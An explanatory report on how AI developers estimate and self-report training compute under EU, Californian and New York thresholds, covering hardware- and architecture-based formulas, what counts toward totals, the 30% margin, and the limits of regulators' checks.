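# Self-reported training compute and verified auditing of AI training and inference

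## Compute thresholds and who reports against them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. Laws in the European Union, California and New York set compute thresholds, and a developer whose model exceeds one takes on extra duties. In all three places, the developer calculates the number itself. Verified auditing would let someone else check that number, or check more generally what a data centre was doing, without relying on the developer's word.

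### Training, inference and the counting of operations

The models that these laws address are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights. The developer's computers take a piece of data, such as a stretch of text, and calculate the network's prediction of each next word, a step called the forward pass. They compare the predictions with the real text, then calculate how to change each weight to reduce the error, a step called the backward pass. They adjust the weights and go on to the next piece. A training run repeats this loop, over trillions of words for a large language model. Most developers begin with a long pre-training run on general data and follow it with shorter rounds of fine-tuning for particular uses.

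Inference means running a trained model. The model answers a question through forward passes, which don't change its weights. A single answer takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but a popular service produces an enormous number of answers. Developers also use inference during training, for instance when one model writes text that another will learn from.

Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, usually data-centre GPUs. Compute is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. (Engineers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, but the laws count total operations.) A worked example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the peak speed of one common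 accelerator, the H100, as 989 trillion operations per second and assumes that training achieves half of it. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would need a little over three weeks to perform 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) and nearly eight months to perform 10^26.

### Why legislators chose training compute

Lawmakers wanted to reach the most capable models before release, but nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists. A developer can estimate training compute in advance because it has to reserve chips and money for a large run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that compute tracks both capability and cost. Across 231 language models, those with more training compute predicted text better, and because compute is expensive, a threshold falls mainly on the developers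 with the most resources. The study also cites as an advantage that outsiders such as cloud companies could potentially verify compute without access to proprietary information, but the laws in force make little use of this.

Training compute correlates with capability only loosely, and the correlation has weakened. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with fewer operations, so the models above a fixed threshold become more capable over time, while some equally capable models fall below it. Some gains now come from work after pre-training, or from letting the model compute for longer when it answers. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute budget for its R1 model on post-training to improve its reasoning. Compute also predicts average performance over many tasks much better than performance on any single task. Erben and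 colleagues therefore recommend using the threshold only as a filter for the ten to twenty most advanced models. They would raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the lower figure covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the lowest of the thresholds in force and the most detailed reporting duty. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) is presumed to be a model "with systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The compute total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The Commission can also designate a model below the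 threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Commission's guidelines set two smaller compute thresholds that are not in the Act. A model that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose once its training compute passes 10^23 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

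Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. This deadline can fall before training starts. The Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run begins, to notify if the estimate exceeds the threshold, and otherwise to keep monitoring the compute they actually use throughout the model's life. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer would typically be sure enough that the model will meet the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run.

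The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how the provider arrived at it. The provider may choose its estimation method, with a tolerated error of 30%. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain that the provider files the notification through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents. Under Annex XI of the Act, the provider must also keep technical documentation, which covers the computational resources and energy used in training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. A provider may argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The provider then bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

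These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce them. It can demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures up to withdrawal from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a provider for failing to notify it of a model, and can designate that model without a notification.

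Article 51(3) lets the Commission adjust the compute threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. There is no sign so far that the review has produced a new figure. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). It also added new prohibitions and enforcement tools.

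It is unclear whether the Commission checks the compute that providers report. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Mondaq's account does not mention training compute in either set. The office is also small for the task, with 36 people in its evaluation unit according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

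A request for documents produces more of the developer's own records, which may well expose a careless figure but are not an independent count. The risk of a fine for misleading answers does give the developer a reason to be honest. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the Act gave the authorities any right to cloud companies' data. The Omnibus has since added on-site inspections and access to premises, records and data, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*. That summary links the new access to AI systems, and it is uncertain whether an inspector could use it to examine how a company trained a general-purpose model. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, and an employee could use it to contradict a false figure.

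*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, November 2026) reported on an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The organisations pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute use.

### California, New York and the revoked federal order

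California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Unlike the EU, California does not ask developers to report the compute figure. Developers judge for themselves whether a model exceeds the threshold, and a developer that concludes its model falls below has nothing to file. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, but would first need some reason to suspect that a model had exceeded the threshold.

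New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) applies from 1 January 2027. It also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to the Californian law. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The state learns from registration which companies consider themselves covered, but the classification still starts from each developer's own count of its training compute.

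The United States has had no federal threshold since January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. President Biden's order, issued in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired a computing cluster above a certain capacity also had to report its location and computing power. A regulator could have compared the two kinds of report.

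| Rule | Threshold | Who produces the number | Independent check of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The provider, who reports it to the Commission | No routine check; the Commission can demand documents |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The developer, who need not report it | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 10^26 operations | The developer | None |
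| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 operations | The developer, who reported to the federal government | None |

### Provers, verifiers and their basic tools

Proposals for closing this gap borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from cryptography. The prover runs the hardware and must show that its declaration is true. The verifier, such as a regulator, an auditor or another state, checks the declaration. A developer that rents its chips may have to share the prover's role with the cloud company that operates them. The prover wants to keep its weights, data and methods secret, but the verifier has no reason to believe a claim it cannot test. Nearly every scheme for verifying compute relies on some standard tools that ease this conflict.

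A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A public formula turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, and even the smallest change to the file produces a very different string. With the widely used formula SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a verifier who holds the hash of a training log can tell whether the log it receives a year later is identical to the original.

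A commitment uses a hash to fix data in advance without revealing them. Suppose that in March a developer combines the figure "2.3 × 10^25 FLOP" with a long random number and gives the regulator only the hash of the two. The random number keeps the regulator from finding the figure by hashing every plausible value until one matches. In June the developer discloses the figure and the random number, and the regulator computes the hash again. A match proves that the figure has not changed since March, but not that it was correct.

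A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. If a chip signs the message "chip 17, 400 hours of use" with its secret key, anyone with the public key can confirm that the chip signed it, and a copy altered to read "40 hours" will fail the check. A false statement can still carry a valid signature if the meter is faulty or the key is stolen.

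What a verifier can achieve with these tools depends heavily on when it starts. If it starts after the training run, it has to work from what the developer chose to keep, such as logs, invoices and the finished weights. It can check these for contradictions, but a hash protects a log only against changes made after the hash was taken, and the number of operations used in training can't be reliably determined from the weights. If evidence is collected while the chips are running, either the developer commits to each stretch of work as it happens or a device outside its control records it. The developer then has to fix its account before it knows which parts the verifier will examine, which makes it much harder to alter the record afterwards. This approach requires equipment and procedures to be in place before the run begins, so it can't be applied to models that already exist.

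## How a developer estimates its training compute

Developers calculate training compute from a few quantities they already track. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods in an annex. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they reached. The architecture-based method multiplies the size of the model by the amount of data it processed. A provider may choose either method or use different methods for different parts of the work.

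A hypothetical run shows how they compare. A developer trains a model with 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 10,000 H100-class chips for 2.53 million seconds, or just over 29 days.

### The hardware-based method

The hardware-based formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds and H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second. U is the utilisation, the average share of the peak speed that the chips achieve.

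At their full speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second each, the 10,000 chips would perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 29 days. Real clusters fall well short of this because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the result of an earlier step. Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%. At 40%, the hypothetical run comes to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It comes to 8.8 × 10^24 at 35% and 1.13 × 10^25 at 45%, so a difference of a few percentage points in utilisation can move the model across the threshold.

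Large runs rarely use the same chips throughout. If the number of chips changes, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results. If the cluster mixes chip types, the developer averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, according to Erben and colleagues. They therefore suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip. Failures hardly affect the total. During the training of Meta's Llama 3, they occurred about every three hours and reduced utilisation by an estimated 1%.

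Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. The figure of 9.89 × 10^14 applies to 16-bit numbers, and chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. The European Commission counts operations equally at every precision, so a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers has to use the higher peak speed. With 8-bit numbers and the same 40% utilisation, the hypothetical cluster would perform 2.0 × 10^25 operations in the same 29 days. Some developers run programs with different precisions on the same chip, and current tools can't measure each program's utilisation separately. For such cases, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the least precise format, which may overstate the total.

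The developer still has to find U. Engineers usually calculate it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations the architecture requires per token, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. If a developer puts this value into the hardware-based formula, the chips, the seconds and the peak speed cancel out, leaving the architecture-based estimate. The two methods then agree because they are the same calculation. An independent hardware-based estimate needs another source for U, such as counters on the chips, although their totals also include operations that the law leaves out.

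### The architecture-based method

In its general form, this method multiplies the number of passes through the network by the number of operations in each pass. For large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind, in which every parameter helps to process every token, the Commission gives a short approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes two operations, because the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. The backward pass takes about four. It needs one multiplication and one addition per parameter to carry the error back to the previous layer, and the same again to work out how the parameter should change.

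For the hypothetical run, 6 × 110 billion × 15 trillion gives 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. The hardware-based formula gives the same result at a utilisation of 39.6%. A developer can make the architecture-based estimate before training starts, because it chooses the model's size and the amount of data in advance, but to estimate U by then it has to predict how well the cluster will perform.

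D counts a token each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters is trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion and the estimated training compute is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The approximation fails for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The most common design, mixture-of-experts, sends each token through a small selection of subnetworks. Erben and colleagues count only the parameters active for each token. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters built from the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters and activates 17 billion of them per token. Using the total for P would overstate the training compute by a factor of about 23.

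Long contexts cause an error in the other direction, because 6 × P × D leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier tokens in the same stretch of text, its context. For a standard design, the omitted work is roughly n / (12 × d) times the counted work, where n is the length of the context in tokens and d is the model's width, or how many numbers represent each token inside the network. A model with 110 billion parameters might have a width of about 10,000. With a context of 8,000 tokens, the omitted work is then about 7% of the counted work. With 128,000 tokens, the true total is more than double the estimate.

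A footnote in the guidelines covers this point, but it compares one twelfth of the context length with the number of parameters, when the derivation requires the model's width. This looks like a mistake, since a model with a billion parameters would pass the test even with a context of a billion tokens. In practice, the simple estimate's error has been small so far, because developers do most of their training on shorter texts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mainly on texts of about 8,000 tokens and used texts of 131,000 tokens for only about 5% of the training. For this model, Erben and colleagues found a difference of about 6% between the simple estimate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed one, 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

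The factor of 6 also assumes that every token goes through both a forward and a backward pass. Generating text takes only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter per token, and some training methods use most of their compute on generation. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so a formula that covered only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. If the developer freezes some parameters during fine-tuning, each frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six.

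A developer therefore has to estimate each phase of training separately. Erben and colleagues do this for a round of preference training on Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. Preference training shows the model pairs of better and worse answers. This round took six operations per parameter per token for the model being trained and two more for a frozen reference copy. With 150 million tokens, the total is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is negligible compared with the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original model.

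### What counts towards the total

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. The provider counts only the compute that contributes directly to updating a model's parameters when deciding whether the model is general-purpose. It counts cumulative compute when deciding whether the model exceeds the threshold for systemic risk, which as a general rule includes everything that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act, so the choice of definition mattered little. Generating synthetic data and training models to reason can now also take a significant share.

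The Commission gives examples for the cumulative total and notes that the list of exemptions may change as the technology develops.

| Compute spent on | Cumulative total | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates of the model's parameters | Must count | Contributes directly to the model |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Must count | Includes samples that the developer discards |
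| Training other models whose weights go into the new one | Must count | Covers merged weights and weights used as a starting point |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | May be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) | Need not count | Purely diagnostic |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Need not count | Helps only through what people learn from it |
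| Training a parent model for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs | Need not count | No reason given |
| Training reward models, which score answers during training, and other auxiliary models | Need not count | No reason given |
| Recomputing activations, the network's intermediate results | Need not count | Only saves memory |

For synthetic data, the Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The developer must count the compute for all 100, because it could not have selected the 10 without the rest. This rule can decide whether a run close to the threshold exceeds it. Suppose the hypothetical developer had used another model with 110 billion parameters to write a trillion tokens of private text, and had included the best tenth in its 15 trillion training tokens. At two operations per parameter per token,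 generating the text would have taken 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, raising the total from 9.9 × 10^24 to 1.01 × 10^25, above the threshold. If only the selected tenth counted, the total would stay below it.

AI companies objected to this rule while the guidelines were still a draft. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry submission from 2025, argues that developers rarely include a whole synthetic dataset in the final training data, and that isolating the compute used to generate the part they include is technically infeasible. Counting discarded samples removes some of this difficulty, because the developer can count the compute for the entire generation job without tracing individual samples. It doesn't settle how to divide the compute for a dataset that several models share.

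Erben and colleagues would leave reusable synthetic data out of the total, although they acknowledge that a recital of the Act includes it. They worry that including it would treat companies differently depending on whether they generate the data or acquire it elsewhere. A developer that generates data through another company's online service also can't observe the hardware used.

The exemption for reward models covers their training but doesn't mention the compute for running them. A trained reward model may score millions of answers while the main model is being trained, and the compute for this scoring appears to count under the general rule.

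A developer that starts from somebody else's model has to include the compute used to train that model, but may be unable to find out the figure, because providers disclose it to the authorities and not necessarily to their customers. The Commission's rule also adds up the compute of combined models, so merging ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train gives a total of 10^26. For a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, which gives 10^25 in the same case. They concede that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

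### The 30% margin

The estimate only has to be accurate, in the provider's "best judgement", to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, especially before training has finished. The provider also has to document its assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

An estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore stand for any true amount between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. The upper end is above the threshold for systemic risk, as it would be for any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24. A model that took 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP still exceeds the threshold, because the margin doesn't raise it, but a provider that had estimated 8 × 10^24 in good faith would have met the Commission's standard of accuracy. In the hypothetical run, the estimates at 35% and 45% utilisation are within 30% of each other, and a provider could defend either if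 it had reason to believe that utilisation figure.

Thirty per cent is also less than the typical disagreement between the two methods. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If a provider reports the lower of two results that far apart, the higher one is outside the margin. The Commission requires only one estimate, but Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both and that the regulator use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. (The study's annex has the harmonic mean instead, but the two means are almost equal when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4.) A large gap between the estimates would also alert the regulator to a possible error.

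### Measurement standards

The main industry guidance, the Frontier Model Forum's 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, predates the Commission's guidelines. It sets out principles that experts agreed on for the Forum, an association of large AI developers. Like the Commission's rules, it counts all operations equally at any precision, accepts either estimation method, and excludes recomputed activations and discarded versions of a model. It has no rule on synthetic data, which is now the most disputed item in the EU's count.

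The Forum considers the architecture-based method more precise and often preferable. For regulation, Erben and colleagues instead prefer the hardware-based method because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design and data. The Forum describes that method as chip-days multiplied by peak speed and doesn't mention utilisation. Applied literally, this formula would give 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the hypothetical run, two and a half times the figure at 40% utilisation. The result can serve as an upper limit, and the Forum suggests the hardware-based method for a first assessment of which models need a closer look.

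The Frontier Model Forum also lets developers ignore small operations if this changes the total by less than 5%. This tolerance covers deliberate simplifications, while the Commission's 30% covers error in the whole estimate, including uncertainty about utilisation. If several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the Forum would have the developer report only the best one in each fixed period, such as six months. Models that are trained separately but work together, such as a chat model and a safety filter, would each have their own total.

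No later technical standard appears to have replaced these documents. The 2025 industry submission complained that there was no standardised method and that developers' figures might not be comparable. Article 53(5) of the Act allows the Commission to set measurement and calculation methods in a delegated act. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes a documentation form that asks providers to describe how they determined the energy used in training if no such act exists.

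## What self-reported estimates can and cannot prove

A regulator can lack the right compute figure for three reasons. The developer may have made an honest mistake about a model close to the threshold, declared the training run but deliberately understated its compute, or never declared the run at all. A regulator can use the developer's own figures to correct many honest mistakes and sometimes to catch a clumsy lie, but cannot use them to detect an undeclared run.

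*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the UK's voluntary arrangements. All three relied on what developers reported and included no independent technical way to check whether a figure was accurate or whether developers had disclosed every relevant run.

### Honest error close to the threshold

The hypothetical run came to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP by one method and 1.0 × 10^25 by the other. If the developer reports its inputs along with the total, the regulator can repeat the calculation. It may then notice, for instance, that the developer applied the 16-bit peak speed to 8-bit training or left out a round of fine-tuning that the technical documentation describes.

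Repeating the calculation doesn't show which of two competent estimates is right. Erben and colleagues cite earlier research in which the two methods usually agreed and never differed by more than a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some inputs. A difference that large can decide which side of the threshold a model falls on. If a developer reports 6 × 10^24 FLOP, an honest estimate by the other method could be 1.2 × 10^25. Better measurement narrows the gap but can't close it, because driver settings, compiler optimisations and the chip's instruction set all affect the final count. Erben and colleagues therefore treat both methods as approximations.

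In this range, a regulator could show that a developer had been careless, but could hardly show that its model exceeded the threshold. The 30% margin also protects estimates made in good faith. The harm is probably small. Compute tracks capability so loosely that a model trained with 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP is unlikely to be more dangerous than one trained with 9.9 × 10^24, and the Commission can designate either based on its capabilities.

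### A declared run with an understated figure

To catch deliberate under-reporting, Erben and colleagues propose concordance checks. The developer reports one estimate based on hardware and another based on architecture, and the regulator compares them with each other and with everything else the developer has disclosed about the training. They give a difference of more than tenfold as an example of an implausible gap, which would be evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could then demand a detailed justification of each estimate, including the inputs. Articles 53 and 91 of the AI Act already let the Commission request such information.

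A test that flags only tenfold gaps between the two estimates can miss false reports. Suppose the regulator uses the geometric mean of the two estimates, and a developer reports an accurate hardware-based figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP but a false architecture-based one. The mean stays below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if the false figure is below 5 × 10^24, so the developer needs a gap of just over fourfold. That is more than honest disagreement would explain, but well short of tenfold. The developer would need a gap of more than tenfold only if the accurate figure exceeded about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator can ask about a smaller gap, but the smaller it is, the more easily the developer can attribute it to differences between the methods.

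If the developer has falsified its whole account consistently, the two estimates will agree. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect such fraud, because the regulator only compares the developer's statements with each other. Agreement is even weaker evidence if the developer derived its utilisation figure from the architecture, because the two methods are then the same calculation.

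The regulator could also make its own estimate from the energy used in training, which providers have to document. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the methods behind a public database of AI models, gives the factors needed. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Including the rest of the server multiplies this by about 1.82, and cooling and other overheads multiply it by another 1.08, for a total of roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At full power, the 10,000 chips in the hypothetical run would use about 9.7 million kilowatt-hours in 29 days. The regulator can calculate the chip-hours from that figure, but it still has to assume a utilisation to estimate the compute. Over the usual range of 20% to 60%, the same energy corresponds to between 5.0 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The energy figure also comes from the developer, unless the regulator obtains meter readings from somebody else.

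Comparing several developers makes the check somewhat stronger. A company that reports 15% utilisation while its competitors achieve 40% on the same chips would have to explain why. Erben and colleagues still don't expect such comparisons to give complete assurance. They write that the authority or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to verify the estimates directly.

If a developer's answers contradict each other, a regulator could fine it for providing misleading information, even when nobody can establish how much compute it really used. The risk of a fine gives honest developers a reason to keep their records in order, but it also encourages dishonest ones to keep their stories simple.

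### A run the developer never declared

If a developer sends no notification, a regulator with only the developer's reports can't tell whether the developer trained no model above the threshold or trained one and didn't report it. In California, the regulator doesn't receive compute figures even for models that exceed the threshold.

The regulator therefore needs a lead from elsewhere, and sometimes the product itself is one. If a company sells an unusually capable model in the EU without notifying the Commission, the Commission can request the technical documentation and designate the model on its own initiative. But a model used only internally has no launch, price list or public test scores. To learn of it, a regulator would have to hear from somebody involved or find the chips, and finding the chips requires evidence about hardware, buildings and electricity that developers' reports don't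 contain.

### Why the exact figure comes too late

Even an honest developer doesn't know its final training compute when a regulator would most like to know it. Erben and colleagues distinguish six points at which a developer's knowledge improves.

| Point in development | Time relative to training | What the developer knows | Drawback of notifying then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before | Design concepts, approximate number of parameters, maximum available compute | Very high uncertainty |
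| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough number of parameters, amount of data, preliminary plan | Compute still substantially uncertain |
| Scaling experiments (smaller trial runs) | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Some uncertainty, and the method may change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, reserved chips | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
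| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of compute and utilisation | Developer has already committed the resources |
| Completion of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Final compute use | Too late for prevention |

The developer can measure total training compute only at the end of training, when the model already exists, so any safeguard meant to apply before a dangerous model is created has to rely on a forecast. Erben and colleagues recommend notification when the developer commits its resources, because the estimate is then fairly reliable and most of the money is still unspent. The study is inconsistent about how much warning this gives, with at most two weeks in the table but three to four weeks in the summary. Either way, the regulator has little time to examine a forecast for a cluster it may never have seen.

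A regulator would also find it hard to punish a developer for an inaccurate forecast. If a developer predicts 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses 1.3 × 10^25, it may have extended the run, achieved better utilisation than it expected or added a round of fine-tuning. The duty to notify depends on when the developer knew the model would meet the threshold, which a compute figure doesn't show. To prove a breach, the regulator would need internal plans and messages from the period.

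Erben and colleagues would reduce the problem by asking developers for information when they allocate the compute, when training ends and when the model is final. In the first notification, the developer would describe the cluster, the expected utilisation, the assumptions behind the estimate, the shortest and longest planned durations and the timetable. The regulator could later compare this plan with the outcome. A developer that had reserved a large cluster for four months and then reported two months of training would have to explain the difference.

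Some newer training methods don't pass through all six points. A developer that updates a model continuously has no single moment of commitment. One that does a lot of further training on an existing model can skip the design work and some of the experiments, which leaves less time between the decision and the finished model. For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to notify could begin when the developer commits to a programme it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period.

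A check made after training is limited by the records that the developer kept. A hardware-based estimate requires utilisation logs for the whole run, while an architecture-based estimate requires the token counts, text lengths and active parameters for each phase. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers keep cluster specifications, measured utilisation, durations, architectural details and the assumptions behind their estimates. They cite Meta's Llama 3 paper as an example of such documentation, although it lacks a specific timetable and full information about the training data.

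If some of these records are missing, a regulator investigating a year later can't easily tell whether they were deleted routinely or to conceal something. For example, a developer might delete the synthetic samples it didn't use. The compute used to generate them counts towards the EU total, but without the generation logs the developer may be unable to show how much it was. A company might also satisfy the Act's documentation duty with totals alone, which would leave the regulator without the data to recalculate them.

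### Estimates by outsiders

Researchers outside the companies also estimate training compute, mostly with the same two methods. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture and data, because hardware-based estimates usually require a guess at utilisation. OpenAI disclosed that training its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 chip-days on V100s. From that figure, Epoch AI estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP by assuming 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation.

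Epoch AI labels its records by uncertainty and gives a 90% interval for each label. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction for "Confident" records, within a factor of 10 for "Likely" records, and within a factor of about 31 for "Speculative" records. A "Confident" estimate must therefore be more than 3 times a legal threshold for its whole interval to lie above the threshold, and a "Speculative" estimate must be more than about 31 times the threshold.

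| Label | Factor of uncertainty | Estimate needed to clear 10^25 FLOP | Estimate needed to clear 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 10 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Speculative | 31 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

Closed models, whose developers publish neither weights nor training details, often receive the widest intervals. Epoch AI classifies its GPT-4 estimate as Speculative because it rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, it also gives a Speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Taken literally, that label means the true figure could be anywhere from about 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^27. Epoch AI's notes give a narrower range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, based mainly on comparisons with other models. If that range is right, the model is well above the EU's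 threshold but could be on either side of California's.

Outside estimates also depend partly on what developers say. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI started from comments by Anthropic that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. A misleading remark about cost would have produced a misleading estimate. The same is true of the most reliable records, which Epoch AI labels Confident when the developer has published the compute or all the inputs. The label describes how much guesswork the estimate involved, so a complete but false disclosure would still get it.

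Benchmark scores can be used to estimate a model's training compute without any technical disclosure. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses these curves to infer how much compute would normally produce the scores of a model whose compute is unknown. Using many benchmarks makes the estimate more stable, and Epoch AI tests it by holding back some of the scores. Epoch AI also takes into account anything known about the developer's hardware.

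Erben and colleagues would have the regulator use this relationship to choose which models to investigate, looking more closely at any that perform unusually well for their reported compute. They also suggest spot checks on models reported as clearly below the threshold. But better algorithms and better data also produce unusually good performance for the reported compute. So does distillation, because the EU lets developers leave the parent model's training out of the total. A company with a lawful low figure could therefore look suspicious. Developers can also raise or lower benchmark scores, so an ordinary score doesn't rule out a false report.

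Researchers need recent models with known compute to keep the curves accurate, and companies now disclose less. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on 100 indicators, the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. The index adopted new indicators in 2025, which may explain part of the fall. Still, training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google published its documents for Gemini 2.5 only after a significant delay.

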